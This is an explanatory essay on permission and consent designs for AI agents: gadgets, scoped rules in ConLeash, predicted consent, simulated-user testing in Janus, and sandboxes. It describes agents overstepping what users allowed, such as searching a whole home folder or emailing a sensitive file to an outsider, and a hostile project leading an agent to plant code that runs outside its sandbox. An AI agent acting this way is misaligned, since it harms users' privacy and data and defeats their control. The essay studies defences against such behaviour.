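When someone uploads a photo to a website, the browser shows her a list of her files, she picks one, and the site receives only that file. Choosing the file also gives the site permission to use it, so she doesn't have to grant access to all her pictures first. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues looked for an equally unobtrusive way to grant access to a user's other resources, such as the camera or data held by other apps.

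Microsoft's patent document *User-driven access control* describes a "gadget", a control that an app displays and the system links to one resource. When the user presses the camera gadget, the system treats the press as permission for the app to use the camera. The system has to control how the gadget looks, because a dishonest app could otherwise label it "Next page".

This avoids most of the problems of trust prompts. The user knows what she is sharing because she has just chosen it, and there is no extra prompt for her to learn to ignore. But it works only when software responds to something she does. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* concludes that apps might not need separate dialogs for resources they use mostly during user interaction, but that background use needs its own authorisation. *How to Ask for Permission*, by Felt, Egelman and colleagues, proposes guidelines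 for choosing a suitable way to grant each permission.

The programmer in the renaming example could grant permission this way by selecting a file and pressing a rename button, which would let the agent read and edit only that file. But people usually give agents broader instructions, such as "Find out why the airline charged me twice," which specify a goal but no file, message or account. The agent may need the user's bank statement, booking or mail, and it will learn which only as it works.

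The right action can also depend on something the agent doesn't know. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages an inbox and receives a request for the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative.

In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues try to extend implied permission to written instructions. A user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob authorises that transfer but not transfers in general. Their system works out which calls each service should expect from the task. It also attaches a record of origin to each value, so that a bank could check that the amount and payee came from the user's request. In tests, the system completed every harmless task without extra permissions and raised a warning whenever the researchers inserted an unrelated operation. However, services would have to adopt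 these checks, and an instruction such as "sort out my inbox" specifies the operations much less precisely than "send $100 to Bob" does.

### How 21 research systems turn wishes into limits

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner divide permission systems into three stages. First, the user specifies a policy stating what the agent may do. The system then derives an internal version of the policy, and finally enforces that version while the agent works.

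| Stage | Approaches (number of systems) |
|---|---|
| Specifying | Plain language (6), no input from the user (5), a choice from fixed options (5), security labels such as "private" (3), structured rules (2), any program the user writes (1) |
| Deriving | Use exactly what the user specified (9), let a model predict the policy (7), let a model translate the user's words (4), translate by fixed rules (2), no internal policy (1) |
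| Enforcing | Checks by ordinary code (12), a model's judgement (3), checking code that a model writes for each task (3), the user's decision each time (3), checking code that a model writes once (1), checks supplied by outside tools (1), none (1) |

Some systems use more than one approach at a stage, and one proposes no enforcement of its own.

Suppose a user writes, "Don't send my documents to strangers." A model might derive a rule that blocks attachments from her Documents folder to anyone outside her address book, and ordinary code could check each email against it. But she agreed only to her original sentence, and the rule would let through documents on her desktop and anything sent to people she added to her address book years ago. Showing her the rule would help, though she would then have another technical text to understand.

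Michael and Roesner found three common aims among the systems. Twelve systems try to keep the user's effort low. Eleven use a formal specification, which states the policy precisely enough for software to reason about it. Twelve use deterministic enforcement, in which the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer. They conclude that no system fully achieves all three. The aims conflict because a model has to interpret whatever the user doesn't spell out.

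They consider AC4A and PRUDENTIA the closest, although AC4A has no concrete formal basis and PRUDENTIA keeps asking the user to decide. Their lists also place a third system, FORGE, under all three headings. They don't explain why FORGE falls short, but a likely reason is that a model translates the user's words into its formal policy and could mistranslate them.

Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two other systems update their policies from the user's answers but don't let her undo the changes. Revocation can be unreliable even where it exists. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can type a request, such as access to her calendar for July, and check the permission the system drafts. But permissions can overlap, so deleting one doesn't necessarily end the access it gave. The user has to find any other permissions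 that give the same access herself. Visual Studio Code users have a similar task when a project inherits trust from a parent folder, because they have to find that folder to revoke the trust.

### One file request in ConLeash

ConLeash, a research system that the survey doesn't include, tries to make "always allow" safer by limiting what it covers. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, designed it to sit between an agent and its MCP servers. Most tools attach a standing permission to a tool's name, so someone who lets a search tool look through one folder has also let it search the rest of her disk. ConLeash instead describes each call by four properties:

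1. Where the data comes from, ordered from one exact file to its parent folder to the whole local disk.
2. Where the data goes, such as the agent's own working memory, the internal network or the internet.
3. Whether the data is sensitive.
4. What the call does: read, write, delete, run a command or start a program.

An earlier grant covers a new call only if the call is no broader than the grant in its source, destination, sensitivity or set of effects. Permission to read a folder therefore covers reading a file in it, but not deleting that file. A grant can also name a particular folder, because two folders may have the same four properties.

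The order is debatable in places. ConLeash ranks the internet as broader than the internal network, so permission to send data to the internet also covers a company's internal services, which may be more sensitive.

Li and colleagues illustrate the process with a user who asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. At the start, she types a fixed rule that the agent must never send files from outside the project folder to external recipients. The agent then asks to search the sales folder for prices.

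A language model labels this call as reading non-sensitive data from a folder into the agent's working memory. A separate program checks the labels against the user's existing permissions and finds no permission that covers the call. ConLeash therefore asks her, offering narrower or broader permissions, such as for the current file or its parent folder. She chooses "always allow" for the sales folder, and ConLeash saves this as a rule.

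| The agent's next step | ConLeash | "Always allow" for each tool |
|---|---|---|
| Search the sales folder again | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Search the whole home folder | Asks again | Proceeds |
| Compress a sensitive file found there and email it to an outsider | Blocks it | Proceeds |

If the user carelessly approves the search of her home folder, the agent can read too much. ConLeash still blocks the email, because it marks the compressed file as sensitive like the original, and her fixed rule overrides any permission she gives.

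ConLeash nearly combines the survey's three aims, since the user mostly clicks, the policy is formal and ordinary code makes the final decision. But that code relies on labels that a model assigns. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan tested how much harm labelling errors could do in a simpler system. That system failed to stop 14% of the tools that "never" rules should have blocked. ConLeash also can't express a time limit, such as permission for today only.

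On a set of 984 mostly artificial sessions, ConLeash made the correct decision 98.2% of the time. Li and colleagues worked out the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure, so the score mainly measures how consistently the model labels calls and doesn't measure whether the boundaries match what people want.

They also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Of 1,435 calls, 291 went beyond what the developer had previously allowed, and ConLeash caught 278 of them. Claude Code's auto mode stopped only six, but it looks for dangerous actions, and many of these calls may have been harmless. ConLeash would therefore have interrupted the developers for about one call in five, which is far fewer than asking about every call but still enough to cause approval fatigue in a long session. Labelling a call took 4.69 seconds on average, although Li and colleagues expect to avoid most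 of this delay by preparing labels in advance.

### What sixteen people can show

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn. Each session was a video call of about an hour, with one of the researchers watching. For the main comparison, each person handled three recorded tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary dialog offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". In four of the six tasks, the agent went further than the user had asked.

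| | Ordinary dialog | ConLeash |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were "always allow" | 13.3% | 46.3% |
| Calls that earlier consent covered | not reported | 41.9% |
| "I understood what I was authorizing" (median, out of 5) | 4 | 5 |
| Comfortable that later actions stayed within what they intended (median, out of 5) | 3 | 5 |

The standing permissions people granted in ConLeash were limited to a folder, a kind of action or something similar, so an increase in them was not the bad sign it would normally be. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. If people were equally likely to prefer either dialog, all 15 would have picked ConLeash in only about one study in 33,000. Standing permissions also rose for 15 of the 16 people. So even this small sample is good evidence that people like these will use narrower options when a dialog offers them.

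It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. Thirteen of the 16 participants said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts stop, yet they seldom chose it in the ordinary dialog, perhaps because a researcher was watching. Three short tasks with each dialog are also too few to show whether people would start clicking the broadest option after a month.

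Asking the user again when an agent crosses a boundary helps only if the user says no. The published results for ConLeash don't include how often people refused the agent's excessive requests, so they can't show that it prevented more harm. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules usually said yes, and they blocked only about 40% of the agent's excessive actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on every action.

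Setting a rule may have made these people feel safe, though Yan's experiment wasn't designed to test that. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the group may have differed from the others.

ConLeash could help because it lets people make a rule when they can see a particular file and know what the agent would use it for, whereas Yan's participants made rules in advance for broad categories. A larger study would have to count refusals to find out whether this difference is enough.

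### Predicting the user's answer

A permission system could also ask users less often by predicting their answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people online and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share data with a tool, such as giving a passport number to a travel-booking service. They could choose to always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

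The prediction system combines two methods. A language model receives the person's past decisions along with her age, education, sex, use of AI and views on privacy. A second model finds people who made similar choices and uses their decisions to predict hers, much as a shop recommends products.

| | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No past decisions | 66.9% |
| Decisions from 1 to 4 earlier tasks | 77.7% |
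| All available past decisions | 85.1% |
| Only the predictions the system was most confident about | 94.4% |

People had allowed sharing in 69% of the test decisions, so a system that always allowed it would have been right more often than the predictor was without past decisions. The predictor is still more useful, because always allowing sharing would disclose everything the user wanted to keep private. With all the available history, the predictor wrongly shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user would have refused. In 1,000 similar requests, it would make about 47 unwanted disclosures and about 100 unnecessary refusals.

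The 94.4% figure covers only a quarter of the requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest. The system also did worst where people disagreed most. It was right about payment details only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it refused to share them when the user would have agreed. Such refusals are fairly safe, but they would make the assistant poor at shopping.

A more basic objection is that predicting someone's consent is not the same as getting it. A neighbour who correctly predicts that you would lend him your car still doesn't have your permission to take it. The problem is worse here because the researchers trained and tested the system only on answers of "always" or "never". When the data was necessary for the task, people chose a one-time answer more than half the time, explicitly telling the assistant to ask again.

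Past answers may also have been poorly informed. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A system that learns from such answers may accurately predict what the user would click, but not what she would choose if she understood the request.

Someone defending prediction could reply that the user consents to the predictor rather than to each disclosure. Such broad consent can be genuine, as when a patient leaves every treatment decision to her doctor. This reply is reasonable if the user switches the predictor on herself, knows roughly how often it is wrong, and has a record of what it has shared. Wu and colleagues accept that a complete system would have to let people make decisions themselves, revoke permissions and correct the predictor, but leave the design of those controls to later work.

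### Testing designs with simulated users

These studies used different tasks and measures, so it is hard to tell which design works best. In July 2026, Brigham and colleagues released Janus, which lets researchers run several designs on the same tasks. The team built six permission assistants that involve the user in different ways and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user.

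No assistant did best in every case. User input made a large difference to privacy and security, and a model's help could make decisions easier. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, which Yan reports might not fit a later case. ConLeash carries the same risk whenever someone chooses the folder instead of the file.

Simulated users make it easy to test many combinations, and Brigham and colleagues warn that designers have to allow for people getting tired of prompts. Janus can show that a design fails when users stop paying attention, but finding out how soon they stop requires tests with real people, because a simulated user is only as careless as its designers make it.

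### Sandboxes

Each of these designs still depends on a person or a model giving the right answer. A sandbox limits the damage from a wrong answer by confining the agent and the programs it starts. For example, the operating system could let them change files in one folder but block them from reading other files or connecting to the internet. A malicious script then couldn't read passwords stored outside that folder or send out any data it found.

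In the renaming example, suppose a sandbox reduces the expected loss from running the project's programs from 60 to 3. The programmer then keeps 82 instead of 25, even if she never reads the dialog. She benefits from using the sandbox if the lost time and features are worth less than 57 to her.

The same principle applies to passwords and keys. According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies often give an agent every credential its role might require. Noyan proposes giving it only those the current task needs, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. IsolateGPT, a project described in the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, instead isolates the outside apps that an assistant uses.

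A sandbox blocks some useful work. Many software projects download components during a build, and their tests may need a database. Without network access, these steps fail and the agent can't check its work. The user can allow access to particular sites, but each one gives hostile code a possible way out. Someone also has to install the project's tools inside the sandbox and decide which folders to include. Programmers can usually manage this, but it is a lot to ask of an office worker who wants help with a spreadsheet. Vendors can take over much of the work, and Claude Code and Codex both offer sandboxes.

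Sandboxes protect least when a task requires the same access that could cause harm. Summer Yue's agent needed access to her mailbox to tidy it, so a sandbox around the agent's computer wouldn't have saved her messages. The mail service could have helped by letting the agent archive messages but not delete them. Similarly, a sandbox that lets an agent read private files and write to strangers doesn't prevent it from leaking those files.

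When an agent works on a copy of the user's files, its mistakes are easier to undo. The user can review the agent's changes and keep the ones she wants. This suits the concerns that *Let the Agent Do It?* reports among practitioners, who cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened, as well as whether the agent had permission for it.

### The designs on the five tests

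| Test | User's own act | Scoped rules (ConLeash) | Predicted permission | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The user sees the item she is sharing | The options name a folder or recipient | At best, a general description of the predictor | The vendor has to explain only what the sandbox lets through |
| Understanding | Good, though she may not know what happens to the data next | Better than with an ordinary dialog, in one small study | May copy her past misunderstandings | She may overestimate the protection |
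| Voluntariness | She refuses by not choosing | She can allow less instead of refusing | She can't refuse a request she never sees | She can keep a limited agent and decline to open the sandbox |
| Specific scope | One item | A kind of action in a chosen place | Whatever the predictor decides | Anything inside the sandbox |
| Revocation | Access can end with the task | She has to withdraw a standing rule | Needs separate controls | She can discard the copy |

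None of these designs can retrieve data that has already left the computer. They also fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. A coding tool could start every unfamiliar project in a sandbox, with a copy of the files and no network access. If the agent needed a file from elsewhere on the disk, the user would select it. The tool would ask for separate approval only before the agent sent data out or changed the original files.

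For the renaming task, the programmer would open the project, let the agent work on the copy and then accept its changes. She would make one decision, after seeing the result, and wouldn't have to trust the project's authors. She would still have to check that the changes only renamed variables, because a hostile project could cause the agent to add code that would run later, outside the sandbox. A tool could help by separately listing any changes that did anything else.
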